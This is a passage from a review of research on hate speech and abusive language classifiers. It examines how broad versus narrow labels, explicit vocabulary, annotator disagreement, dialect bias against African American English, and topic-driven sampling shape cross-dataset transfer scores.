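*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) annotated 240,000 tweets drawn at random from a single day in 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful outnumbered hateful ones in every language and country, from 2.5 to 1 in French to 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A classifier that flagged exactly the offensive and hateful tweets would therefore have a precision on hate speech of only 0.29 in French and 0.05 in Portuguese.

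Classifiers trained on the narrower hate speech label also have trouble separating hateful posts from offensive ones. For each language and country, Tonneau and colleagues took the best-performing model and looked at the 50 tweets it scored as most hateful. On average, 32% of them were offensive but not hateful. In English, Arabic and Portuguese, and in the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these 50.

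### The toxicity classifier, class by class

Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko tested their Wikipedia-trained classifier, a real example of overlap, on four harmful classes and one normal class. The last column shows the number of errors in each class, calculated from their figures.

| Class | Tweets | Flagged as toxic | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta dataset) | 27,150 | 94% | 1,629 missed |
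| Hateful (Founta dataset) | 4,965 | 62% | 1,887 missed |
| Racist (Waseem and Hovy dataset) | 1,976 | 35% | 1,284 missed |
| Sexist (Waseem and Hovy dataset) | 3,430 | 26% | 2,538 missed |
| Normal (Founta dataset) | 53,851 | 4% | 2,154 wrongly flagged |

This order fits the overlap explanation, since abusive is the only broad label of the four. The gap between abusive and hateful tweets is the best evidence, because both come from the Founta dataset. The lower figures of 35% and 26% come from a different dataset with its own search terms, so the label may not be the only reason for the further drop.

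The classifier still missed 38% of the hateful tweets, even though the toxic class explicitly includes hateful comments. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko attribute this to the training comments, which include hateful content about minority groups but cover the different groups very unevenly. Annotators follow the definition when they label a comment, but the classifier learns only from the comments they labeled, so a broadly defined label can have a much narrower range of training examples.

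The overall macro-F1 is high despite these failures because the harmful classes differ in size. Multiplying each class's size by its rate gives about 30,183 harmful tweets caught, 7,338 missed and 2,154 normal tweets wrongly flagged. Precision is then 0.93 and recall 0.80. F1 is 0.86 for harmful tweets and 0.92 for benign ones, and the average of 0.89 matches the overall score in the paper's results. Abusive tweets make up 72% of the harmful tweets, while sexist tweets make up 9% of them and 35% of the misses. If the four harmful classes were equal in size and the total number of harmful tweets stayed the same, recall would be 0.54 and macro-F1 would be 0.76.

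In the same figures, the choice of benign class also affects the classifier's score on real tweets. With only the hateful tweets counted as harmful and only the normal tweets as benign, its harmful-class F1 is 0.60. Adding the 27,150 abusive tweets to the benign class lowers its precision from 0.59 to 0.10 and its F1 to 0.17, even though the classifier and the hateful tweets are the same.

### Tagging tweets and comparing vocabularies

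Swamy and colleagues' OLID-trained classifier ranked the abusive, hateful and sexist tweets in the same order, and missed more than half of the sexist ones. OLID's definition of offensive covers any insult, including sexist ones, but very few of its tweets contain sexist insults. When Swamy and colleagues searched OLID's 14,100 tweets for terms from a lexicon of slurs, they got 55 hits for sexist terms and 567 for racist ones. They describe most of the data as political. They also suggest that the classifier misses many sexist tweets because the insult is implicit.

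OLID's lower levels sort offensive tweets by target, which allows a rough check on whether hate speech corresponds to "offensive and aimed at a group". It mostly does not. The classifier assigned only 25% of the Davidson dataset's hate speech and 27% of the Founta dataset's hateful tweets to the group category, and 63% and 52% to the category for insults aimed at individuals. Most definitions of hate speech include attacks on one person because of their group, so a scheme that records only whom a tweet targets will put much hate speech in the individual category. The evidence is weak, since the classifier's macro-F1 at this level was only 0.62 on OLID's test set.

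Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared labels without training a classifier on any of them. They used fastText word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words found in similar contexts. They averaged the word vectors in each post, then averaged the posts in each class, and measured the distance between the class averages. Their six datasets were the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the Davidson dataset, HatEval, a set of misogynous tweets, a set of aggressive Facebook posts, and about 160,000 Wikipedia comments with six overlapping labels, including toxic and identity hate.

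Classes with the same name were often far apart. The Davidson dataset's hate speech class was closest to the identity hate class in the Wikipedia comments and the hate speech class in HatEval, and further from all the Waseem and Hovy classes. One likely reason is that a slur alone is enough for a positive label in the Waseem and Hovy dataset but not in the Davidson dataset. Yin and Zubiaga note that other studies have found poor transfer between these two datasets.

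The Davidson dataset's offensive tweets, however, were close to the misogynous tweets and to the Waseem and Hovy dataset's sexist ones, while none of the five classes nearest to the Davidson dataset's hate speech was about women. This supports the explanation above for why merging the two Davidson classes seemed to help a classifier find sexism.

Other results from the same study count against at least the simplest form of the overlap account. Fortuna and colleagues found that toxicity in the Wikipedia comments and aggression in the Facebook posts were far apart, although both are umbrella terms, and that the hate speech classes were more coherent with one another. If similar class averages were enough for transfer, hate speech should transfer better than the broad labels, but the same team later found the reverse in experiments.

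Class averages can also be misleading about a single pair of classes. Among classes from other datasets, toxic Wikipedia comments were closest to the Waseem and Hovy dataset's sexist tweets, closer even than misogynous tweets. But a classifier trained on the toxic Wikipedia comments caught only 26% of those sexist tweets. A class average mixes the words that make posts abusive with words about the posts' topics. It also leaves out the benign class, which a classifier learns to distinguish from the abusive one.

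Fortuna and colleagues also measured how much the posts within each class differ. Classes about one kind of target or act, such as racism, misogyny and threats, were the most uniform. The Davidson dataset's hate speech class was the most varied of all 17, more so than the toxic or offensive classes. A label that covers a narrow kind of harm but any target can therefore be harder to learn from a given number of examples than a broad label, because its examples have less in common. The Davidson dataset also has only 1,430 examples of hate speech.

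Finally, they tested how well Perspective API's toxicity score separated each class from the posts that the same dataset marked as harmless. It did best on toxicity and offence, less well on sexism and hate speech, and worst on classes such as racism, aggression and threats. Class sizes could explain much of this ranking. In the Davidson dataset, a rule that flags everything scores an F1 of 0.90 on the offensive tweets and 0.41 on the hate speech.

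Annotators do not always apply a broad label to comments that they give one of its narrower labels. In the Wikipedia comments, insult, threat and identity hate are meant to be kinds of toxicity, but Fortuna and colleagues found 301 comments labelled as insults and 54 labelled as identity hate that were not labelled toxic.

### The same tweets under two labels

The comparisons so far change both the posts and the label, except the one between abusive and hateful tweets in the Founta dataset. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, changed only the label. To create AbuseEval, they took the tweets that OLID's annotators had marked offensive and decided whether each was also abusive, meaning hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend a person or group. They did not count swearing with no target, quotations of someone else's abuse without endorsement,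 or messages that nobody could interpret without context.

Of the 4,400 offensive tweets in the training set, 1,651 (38%) were not abusive by this standard. Untargeted swearing accounts for only some of these, because OLID's annotators had marked 1,321 of them as having a target. All the tweets that OLID counts as inoffensive stayed in the benign class, so the abusive tweets are a strict subset of the offensive ones. In the test set, 178 of the 240 offensive tweets are abusive. A perfect offence classifier would therefore have a precision of 0.74 on the abusive label, a perfect abuse classifier would have a recall of 0.74 on the offensive label, and each would have an F1 of 0.85 on the other's label.

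In *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2021) further trained BERT on about 1.5 million comments from Reddit communities banned for offensive, abusive or hateful content. They then trained separate copies of the resulting model, also called HateBERT, on OLID, AbuseEval and HatEval, and tested each copy on the other two datasets. The precision, recall and macro-F1 below are theirs. The harmful-class F1 is calculated from the precision and recall.

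| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | Harmful-class F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLID (offensive) | AbuseEval (abusive) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| AbuseEval | OLID | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| OLID | HatEval (hateful) | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| HatEval | OLID | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| AbuseEval | HatEval | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| HatEval | AbuseEval | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

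As expected for nested labels, the first two rows show that precision falls when a classifier trained on the broader label is tested on the narrower one, and recall falls in the reverse direction. Label mismatch alone would lower precision to 0.74 in the first row and recall to 0.74 in the second. The observed values are 0.55 and 0.40, and the additional loss is ordinary classifier error.

HatEval is an exception to the pattern. Its classifier misses most offensive tweets, as a narrow classifier should, but more than half of the tweets it flags are not offensive according to OLID's annotators. If the classifier had learned a subset of offensive language, its precision would be near 1. It evidently learned something else from HatEval's tweets, which a difference in definitions cannot explain.

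The broad label's advantage in transfer between OLID and HatEval depends on the metric. By harmful-class F1, the OLID classifier scores 0.59 on HatEval, while the HatEval classifier scores 0.26 on OLID. But the flag-everything rule also scores 0.59 on HatEval. By macro-F1, the two directions are almost equal, and with ordinary BERT in place of HateBERT, transfer from HatEval to OLID is better (0.57 against 0.55).

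The broad label also transfers better when each classifier is compared with one trained on the target dataset. On HatEval's test set, the HateBERT classifier trained on OLID scores 0.03 higher in macro-F1 than the one trained on HatEval, although the latter is a weak baseline, scoring only 0.52 there. On OLID, the classifier trained on HatEval scores 0.27 lower than the one trained on OLID.

The cleanest comparison in the table is between OLID and AbuseEval as sources for HatEval, because their training tweets are identical and only the labels differ. Training on the narrower label, abusive, gives a macro-F1 of 0.62, against 0.55 for offensive. Caselli and colleagues found a similar gap in the earlier study with ordinary BERT, 0.59 against 0.53. Harmful-class F1 is slightly higher with the offensive label, because the classifier trained on it flags more tweets and so catches more of the hateful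 ones.

Removing untargeted swearing from the harmful class brought it closer to hate speech, and the classifier made fewer false alarms. A broader label therefore does not always give a higher macro-F1. More consistent labelling may also have contributed to the gain, since crowdworkers labelled OLID, while researchers applied the AbuseEval labels using a detailed decision tree.

A low score in most cross-dataset tests could come from a difference in how the label is defined, a difference in the posts, or both. In the preprint of *HateBERT*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) use "generalisability" only for performance on new data annotated for the same phenomenon under the same guidelines, and "portability" for performance on a related but different phenomenon.

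### Whether annotators agree more on broad labels

A related claim is that broad labels transfer better because annotators apply them more consistently, which gives a classifier cleaner examples. Part of this is true by arithmetic, because merging two labels removes every disagreement between them and creates no new ones. Raw agreement therefore never falls when labels merge, whether or not annotators found the broader question easier.

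*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The three disagreed on 950 posts, about half of the test set. In 405 of those (43%), the only dispute was between hate speech and offensive. Merging these two labels would reduce the share of disputed posts from about half to under 30%. If the disagreements were spread evenly over the three pairs of labels, at most a third would be between hate speech and offensive, so the disagreements are moderately concentrated on that pair.

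HateXplain annotators who chose different harmful labels for a disputed post mostly seem to have reacted to the same words. Each annotator highlighted the words that justified their label, and in 58% of the pairs who disagreed in this way, the highlighted words overlapped by more than half. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the annotators saw the same content and differed over where offence becomes hate. They concede that with three annotators per post they cannot fully separate such differences from mistakes.

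Classifiers also tend to make more errors on posts with this kind of disagreement. BERT trained on the majority labels correctly classified 80% of the posts on which annotators agreed and 58% of those on which they disagreed.

In two datasets, however, annotators agreed less on offensive posts than on hateful or normal ones. Annotators in HateXplain disagreed on 68% of the posts whose majority label was offensive, 51% of the hateful ones and 36% of the normal ones. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) reports that all five annotators agreed on 31% of the offensive Amharic tweets, 38% of the hateful ones and 49% of the normal ones. Both schemes use "offensive" to mean "offensive but not hateful", which makes it a middle category with a disputed border on each side, unlike in OLID, where it is an umbrella term.

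Figures for umbrella labels are higher, but they are hard to compare:

| Study | What annotators decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *HateBR* | Offensive or not | 0.75 (chance-corrected) |
| *HateBR* | How offensive | 0.47 (chance-corrected) |
| *Agreeing to Disagree* | Offensive or not | High or very high on over 90% of tweets |
| *HateDay* | Hateful, offensive or neutral | All three annotators on 93.4% of tweets |
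| *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!* | Explicitly abusive, implicitly abusive or not abusive | 0.61, then 0.86 after discussion (chance-corrected) |

*HateBR* (2021), a study of Brazilian Instagram comments, has the most direct contrast, because one team made both decisions and the scores are corrected for chance agreement. But the second decision was about degree, so the study shows that finer distinctions are harder and gives little evidence about labels for one kind of harm. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) reports on a sample of tweets from OffensEval, a competition on offensive language. About three-quarters of the tweets were inoffensive, and raw agreement is easy to reach when most posts are plainly harmless. This problem is greater in *HateDay*, where hateful tweets were under 2% of every sample. Its annotators reached 93.4% agreement with a scheme that includes the narrow label, but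 they had also practised until their chance-corrected agreement reached 0.7.

*Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports a mean disagreement, on its measure, of 0.50 for posts labelled hateful and 0.13 for the rest. This comparison is between harmful and benign posts, and the same gap could appear under a broad label.

None of these studies had the same annotators label the same posts with both a broad and a narrow label, so the claim remains plausible but untested. HateXplain comes closest, and its figures suggest one way in which agreement could affect transfer. Two teams that share a written definition of hate speech but draw the line between hateful and offensive at different points will label different posts as hateful, and a classifier trained on one team's data will score lower on the other's. A label that merges hateful and offensive posts does not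 depend on that line, but it still depends on the line between offensive and normal, and at least one annotator chose normal for 545 of HateXplain's 950 disputed test posts.

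## Explicit words and implicit abuse

Posts with differently defined labels can still contain the same words. Toxic, abusive and offensive posts often contain profanity or insults, which people use on every platform, so a classifier that learns those words from one dataset can use them to classify posts in another. Whether a post is hate speech depends more often on the target, the context and what the writer implies. Bourgeade and colleagues give this as the reason classifiers trained on broad labels transfer better, citing the experiments of Fortuna and colleagues.

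Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, give "stop editing this, you dumbass" as an example of explicit abuse. Their examples of implicit abuse include "i havent had an intelligent conversation with a woman", which is sexist but contains no abusive word. A classifier that relied only on a list of insults would miss the second comment.

### What the classifiers learn

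Wiegand and colleagues listed the ten words most strongly associated with the harmful class in two Twitter datasets. In the Founta dataset, all ten are swear words, insults or slurs. In the Waseem and Hovy dataset, the top four are "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", because many of the sexist tweets are about female sports commentators. The Founta words are useful for detecting abuse on almost any site, but "commentator" predicts abuse only where people are abusing commentators.

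Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, counted how often slurs and swear words occur in each class of three datasets. They used 1,532 slurs from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, and 298 swear words from another list. The table, calculated from their counts, shows the share of tweets in each class that contain at least one of these words.

| Dataset | Hate speech or abuse | Other offensive language | Benign class |
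|---|---|---|---|
| AbuseEval | 26% (abusive) | 41% (offensive but not abusive) | 6% |
| Founta dataset | 54% (hateful) | 87% (abusive) | 8% (including spam) |
| Davidson dataset | 98% (hate speech) | over 99% (offensive) | 96% |

The Founta figures are the strongest evidence for the vocabulary explanation. Nearly half of the hateful tweets contain none of the keywords, compared with about an eighth of the abusive ones. The gap in AbuseEval follows partly from its label definitions, because tweets labelled offensive but not abusive include untargeted swearing. The Davidson figures are weak evidence of how people express hate, because the tweets were collected by searching for Hatebase terms.

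Yin and Zubiaga distinguish between how many keywords a dataset contains and how strongly those keywords are associated with its labels. Keywords are common throughout the Davidson dataset, including its benign class, so they do little to predict the label. Cramér's V, which measures this association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), is 0.76 for the Founta dataset, 0.36 for AbuseEval and 0.16 for the Davidson dataset when calculated from Yin and Zubiaga's counts.

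They then trained BERT on each dataset to sort tweets into the three classes. All three classifiers tended to label harmful tweets without keywords as normal. They did better on harmful tweets with keywords, but often mistook hate speech for merely offensive language. They also flagged some harmless tweets that contained keywords. The Founta classifier did this most often, and the Davidson classifier least often, probably because its training data included thousands of harmless tweets with keywords. Overall, the classifiers were much more likely to miss implicit abuse than to flag harmless swearing.

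### Explicit abuse and transfer scores

Wiegand and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on each of six datasets, with posts labeled only as harmful or benign, and tested it on the other five. They also estimated the share of harmful posts in each dataset that are explicit by counting those with at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The estimate is a lower bound, since no lexicon is complete, but after reading a sample of posts they were fairly confident that it ranked the datasets correctly.

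| Dataset | Explicit share of harmful posts | Macro-F1 on its own dataset | Average macro-F1 on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments from a Kaggle competition (toxic) | 77% | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Founta dataset (abusive, hateful) | 76% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Flames (abusive messages) | 65% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech collection from 2012 | 51% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset (racist, sexist) | 44% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
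| Facebook posts (aggressive) | 33% | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The three datasets with the most explicit abuse form the cluster that Yin and Zubiaga's earlier survey describes. Classifiers trained on one of them averaged 0.77 on the other two, while classifiers trained on one of the three datasets with less explicit abuse averaged only 0.58 on the other two in that group. For every target dataset, including those with mostly implicit abuse, the best outside training source was either the Wikipedia comments or the Founta dataset.

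The Facebook posts do not fit this pattern, since they have the lowest explicit share, yet the classifier trained on them transferred better than the two trained on hate speech, racism and sexism. Aggression is a broad label, so breadth may help even without much explicit vocabulary, although one dataset is not enough to show this. OLID also casts doubt on the pattern. Only 32% of its offensive tweets contain a slur or swear word from Yin and Zubiaga's keyword lists, but it transferred as well as any other source in Swamy and colleagues' grid. The lists may miss milder insults, so the true explicit share is probably higher.

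The three datasets with the most explicit abuse also have broad labels and began as random samples, whereas the makers of the other three chose topics or search terms likely to turn up abuse. Wiegand and colleagues do not know why random samples contain more explicit abuse. People may swear more than they insinuate, or annotators may notice swearing more easily. If annotators overlook implicit abuse, it ends up in the benign class, and the measured share of explicit abuse depends partly on what they noticed.

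Yin and Zubiaga dispute that explicit datasets transfer better in general. In their experiment, the AbuseEval classifier had the lowest average macro-F1 on the other two datasets (0.52, against 0.56 for each of the other classifiers). But it did better on harmful tweets without keywords, which the overall score concealed because the Davidson and Founta datasets consist largely of explicit language. Similarly, the Davidson classifier did better on the implicit tweets in the Founta dataset than the Founta classifier did on those in the Davidson dataset. They conclude that explicit training data helps only with explicit posts, and that earlier researchers missed this because they looked only at macro-F1.

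### How far a word list gets

Yin and Zubiaga's counts allow a rough check on how much of a transfer score swearing alone can explain. The table compares the macro-F1 of a rule that flags a tweet if and only if it contains one of their keywords with the scores of Swamy and colleagues' BERT classifiers on datasets outside their training data. The rule treats all the harmful labels as one class, as Swamy and colleagues did.

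| Target dataset | Keyword rule | BERT trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset | BERT trained on broader datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta dataset | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| OLID | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.69–0.75 |
| Davidson dataset | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.73–0.76 |

The comparison is approximate, because the rule was scored on whole datasets, with Founta's spam counted as benign. Still, on the Founta dataset the rule scores within 0.05 of the best transferred classifiers and slightly above the 0.86 of Wiegand and colleagues' classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. A high score on this dataset is therefore weak evidence that a classifier recognises anything beyond swearing.

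The other two targets are better tests. The rule flags 99% of the Davidson dataset, so it is useless there, while the broadly trained classifiers score at least 0.73. They must have learned more than whether a listed word is present, perhaps which listed words are usually abusive and which words surround them. The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, by contrast, scored below the word list on two of the three targets.

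### False alarms on harmless swearing

A classifier that mostly detects swearing should wrongly flag friendly or emphatic swearing. Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found this when they sorted their test tweets into 20 topics with a topic model, which groups texts by the words they share. One topic consisted almost entirely of profanity, and in it their Wikipedia-trained classifier caught 99 to 100% of the harmful tweets but labeled only 26% of the normal ones as normal.

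Only 0.1% of the normal tweets, or roughly 50, fell into the profane topic, compared with about 3,600 abusive and hateful tweets from the Founta dataset. A classifier that flags every tweet in this topic would therefore match the annotators' labels about 99% of the time. That agreement is less reassuring if the annotators were themselves reacting to the swear words.

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports signs that annotators labelled some harmless tweets as harmful because they contained swear words. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the Founta dataset with the abusive and hateful tweets merged. The classifier flagged 65% of the harmless tweets that contained a swear word, but its F1 for the harmful class was 0.97 on tweets with swear words, because annotators had marked nearly all of them as harmful. When the researchers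 read part of the test set, they found many labelling errors. One apparent error is a tweet in which the writer uses a mild swear word to complain that they annoy even themselves.

Zhou and colleagues also ran the classifier on a test set that reverses the usual association between swearing and toxicity. It contains 3,000 sentences written for the purpose. The 300 toxic ones, such as a remark that French people smell, contain almost no swearing. The classifier did poorly, as did every other version they tried.

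Explicit words don't always cause false alarms. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 set of hand-written test cases on which four hate speech detection systems classified harmless profanity almost perfectly. The same systems correctly classified only about 18 to 40% of the harmless cases with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contains plenty of harmless profanity but few slurs used in solidarity.

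### African American English

Speakers of African American English (AAE) are among the people most exposed to these false alarms. Two of the ten words most strongly associated with harm in the Founta dataset are spellings of the n-word that end in "-a". Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that African Americans typically use this form innocuously, unlike the form ending in "-er".

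Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated the dialect of each tweet from its vocabulary and compared it with the annotators' labels. The broad labels correlated more strongly with African American English than the hate speech labels did. In the Davidson dataset, the correlation was 0.42 for offensive and −0.06 for hate speech. In the Founta dataset, it was 0.36 for abusive and 0.14 for hateful.

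Classifiers trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The third column below gives the rates at which Sap and colleagues' neural classifiers wrongly assigned each label to test tweets. The fourth gives the rates at which Davidson and colleagues' simpler word-based classifiers assigned each label to tweets from a much larger collection. In both columns, the first figure is for AAE and the second for English typical of white Americans. Sap and colleagues report that their findings also hold for the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which they analyze in a supplement.

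| Source dataset | Label | Wrongly assigned | Assigned in the larger collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson dataset | Offensive | 46.3% / 9.0% | 17.3% / 6.5% |
| Davidson dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% / 3.8% | 4.9% / 1.9% |
| Founta dataset | Abusive | 26.0% / 4.5% | 17.8% / 8.0% |
| Founta dataset | Hateful | 1.7% / 0.8% | 11.1% / 6.1% |
| Waseem and Hovy dataset | Sexist | in the supplement | 8.3% / 4.8% |
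| Waseem and Hovy dataset | Racist | in the supplement | 0.1% / 0.3% |

The Davidson-trained classifier wrongly labeled nearly half of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive. The larger collection has no abuse labels, so some of the difference there could reflect real differences in what people wrote. The false positive rates avoid that problem but depend on the annotators' labels being correct. If annotators also mislabeled inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, the true rates are higher.

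Narrow labels do not solve the problem. Davidson and colleagues tested classifiers on AAE tweets containing the n-word with the "-a" ending. The classifier trained on the Founta dataset labeled 91% of them hateful and 9% abusive, and the one trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 58% hate speech and 42% offensive. The Waseem and Hovy dataset has an even narrower label, sexism, and the classifier trained on it applied that label to 96% of AAE tweets containing the word "bitch".

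Annotators treated the n-word differently in the Founta and Davidson datasets. Yin and Zubiaga found a tweet in the Founta dataset labelled hateful although it uses the word in a reclaimed sense, while the Davidson annotators consistently labelled similar tweets offensive. Other researchers objected that the word should not be called offensive when speakers of African American English use it so widely. Davidson and colleagues agree that moderators should not penalise African Americans for using it, but ask what should happen when a white user directs it at a Black user. The annotators could not answer that question from the text alone because they did not know who had written the tweet.

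These errors can inflate a transfer score. If the annotators of two datasets both mark friendly AAE tweets as offensive, a classifier that learns this mistake from one dataset is scored as correct when it repeats it on the other. Merging hateful and offensive tweets into one class makes this more likely, because the labels then match even if one group of annotators chose "hateful" and the other chose "offensive".

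*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found the same bias in toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier. On average, the classifier scored AAE text as 1.8 times more toxic than standard American English. For identity hate, the narrower label, the ratio was 8.8. Ratios can exaggerate a difference when the scores are low, as they often are for rare classes, but the result is another sign that narrowing the label does not remove the bias.

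### Debiased training and corrected labels

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to make their RoBERTa classifier rely less on swear words and dialect. In debiased training, they trained it together with a simple model that saw only the biased feature, such as the number of swear words in a tweet. The simple model accounted for what that feature could predict, which pushed the main classifier to learn from the rest of the text. They discarded the simple model after training. They also tried training on only the third of the training tweets that a model had found hardest to classify.

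The researchers also corrected some of the training labels. They took tweets in African American English that had been labelled toxic and used the language model GPT-3 to rewrite them in standard English. When a classifier classed the rewritten version as harmless, they changed the original tweet's label. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

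| Training method | Harmful-class F1 | False positive rate, tweets with swear words | False positive rate, AAE tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.923 | 65% | 16.8% |
| Debiased for swear words | 0.856 | 44% | not reported |
| Debiased for dialect | 0.923 | not reported | 16.1% |
| Hardest third of the data | 0.926 | 62% | 13.7% |
| Corrected AAE labels | 0.916 | not reported | 12.7% |

Debiasing for swear words reduced the false alarms by about a third but lowered F1 by 0.07. Some of that drop may not reflect worse classification, because the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels, and a classifier that repeats those errors scores higher. For dialect, correcting the labels worked best, with little loss in performance. It also narrowed the gap between tweets by African American and white authors in a separate collection. The standard classifier flagged 12.6% of tweets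 by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors, while the one trained on corrected labels flagged 10.6% and 6.9%.

Better instructions can prevent some of these errors before training starts. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average rating for tweets in African American English was 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when the researchers told them the likely dialect. About three-quarters of the workers were white, so a different group might have responded differently.

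### Large language models and reclaimed slurs

Large language models can follow written definitions, so a moderator could tell them that some slurs are reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested this on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. It compared four general-purpose models with four built for moderation, all released in 2024 or earlier, and measured their agreement with annotators from the communities that had reclaimed the slurs. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected from guessing.

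WildGuard, a moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, but it is designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so social media posts are an unusual input for it. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions helped some models and made others worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most, with its F1 for detecting reclaimed use rising from 0.45 to 0.64. It improved by becoming more lenient towards all the posts, including derogatory ones, and was no better at distinguishing reclaimed from derogatory use.

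The annotators also disagreed with one another. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026), which collected the annotations, reports chance-corrected agreement of 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for a homophobic slur and 0.21 for "bitch". The study recruited its 21 annotators through networks of AI researchers. When members of the same community agree so little, no classifier can match all of them, and a majority vote hides much of the disagreement.

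### Training on implicit hate

Other researchers have tried to improve the detection of hate that contains no abusive words. According to *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), current models detect explicit hate relatively well but are much worse at detecting implicit hate. One remedy is to train on datasets made for this purpose, such as Latent Hatred, a collection of implicitly hateful tweets, or ToxiGen. *Towards Generalizable Generic Harmful Speech Datasets for Implicit Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reviews methods that build on these datasets. One trains a model to represent explicit and implicit hate against the same target in similar ways, so that what it learns from slurs also helps it detect insinuation.

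Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*, took recent models that turn text into lists of numbers representing its meaning and trained them further on implicit hate. Macro-F1 improved by up to 1.1 points on the source dataset and up to 20.35 points on other datasets, though typical gains may be much smaller. A model that relied less on words peculiar to its training data would show this kind of contrast. All the data was hate speech, so transfer improved without a broader label.

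## Sampling, topics and the share of harmful posts

Most of the narrow labels in the transfer experiments come from datasets that researchers also collected narrowly. Harmful posts are rare in a random sample, so dataset makers often use focused sampling, collecting posts by keyword, topic or author to find more of them. A classifier trained on such data may fail on other datasets mostly because it learned the topics and authors in its training data, rather than because its label is narrow. *xList-Hate* (2026), which proposes a checklist method for detecting hate speech, treats it as established that supervised detectors often learn shortcuts specific to one dataset.

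### Topics that give the label away

The searches used to build the Waseem and Hovy dataset returned many tweets about women in sport, which is why "commentator" and "football" predict its harmful class so well. To test the effect of relying on such words, Wiegand and colleagues trained a fastText classifier on the dataset and ran it on 500 randomly chosen tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, but the researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5% abusive. It must therefore have flagged at least two-thirds of the harmless tweets.

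The same words also inflate the score on the source dataset. Wiegand and colleagues picked 25 words that have nothing to do with abuse from the 100 most strongly associated with the harmful class, and deleted them from every tweet. Macro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Deleting the 17 search terms that Waseem and Hovy had used lowered it to 0.76. One of these terms, "WomenAgainstFeminism", was associated with harmful tweets, while another, "gamergate", was associated with benign ones. The deleted words make up about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and other topic words surely remain, since the researchers checked only the top 100.

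Two other datasets in their comparison have the same problem. In the hate speech collection from 2012, "CBS" and "Hollywood" are among the most predictive words, because many of its antisemitic posts claim that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in hateful posts. In the aggressive Facebook posts, common Arabic personal names predict aggression.

Focused sampling does not always ruin transfer, though. OLID and the Davidson dataset also came from keyword searches, and classifiers trained on either did well in the grid of Swamy and colleagues. The Davidson search terms came from a hate speech lexicon, so the words that predict its harmful class are probably mostly abusive ones, which also predict harm in other datasets. Transfer seems to suffer when the search brings in a topic on which nearly all the collected posts are harmful. The poor results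 from the harassment dataset of Pamungkas and Patti suggest that a broad label does not prevent this problem.

### A few prolific authors

Wiegand and colleagues also found that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the Waseem and Hovy dataset, and a single account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A text classifier isn't given the account names, but it can learn an author's favourite subjects and phrasing.

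In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) recovered 14,949 of the tweets, by 1,590 users, and found that two of those users had written 65% of the hateful ones. A rule that labels every tweet by one of them racist, every tweet by the other sexist and everything else benign would reach a macro-F1 of 0.87 without using the text.

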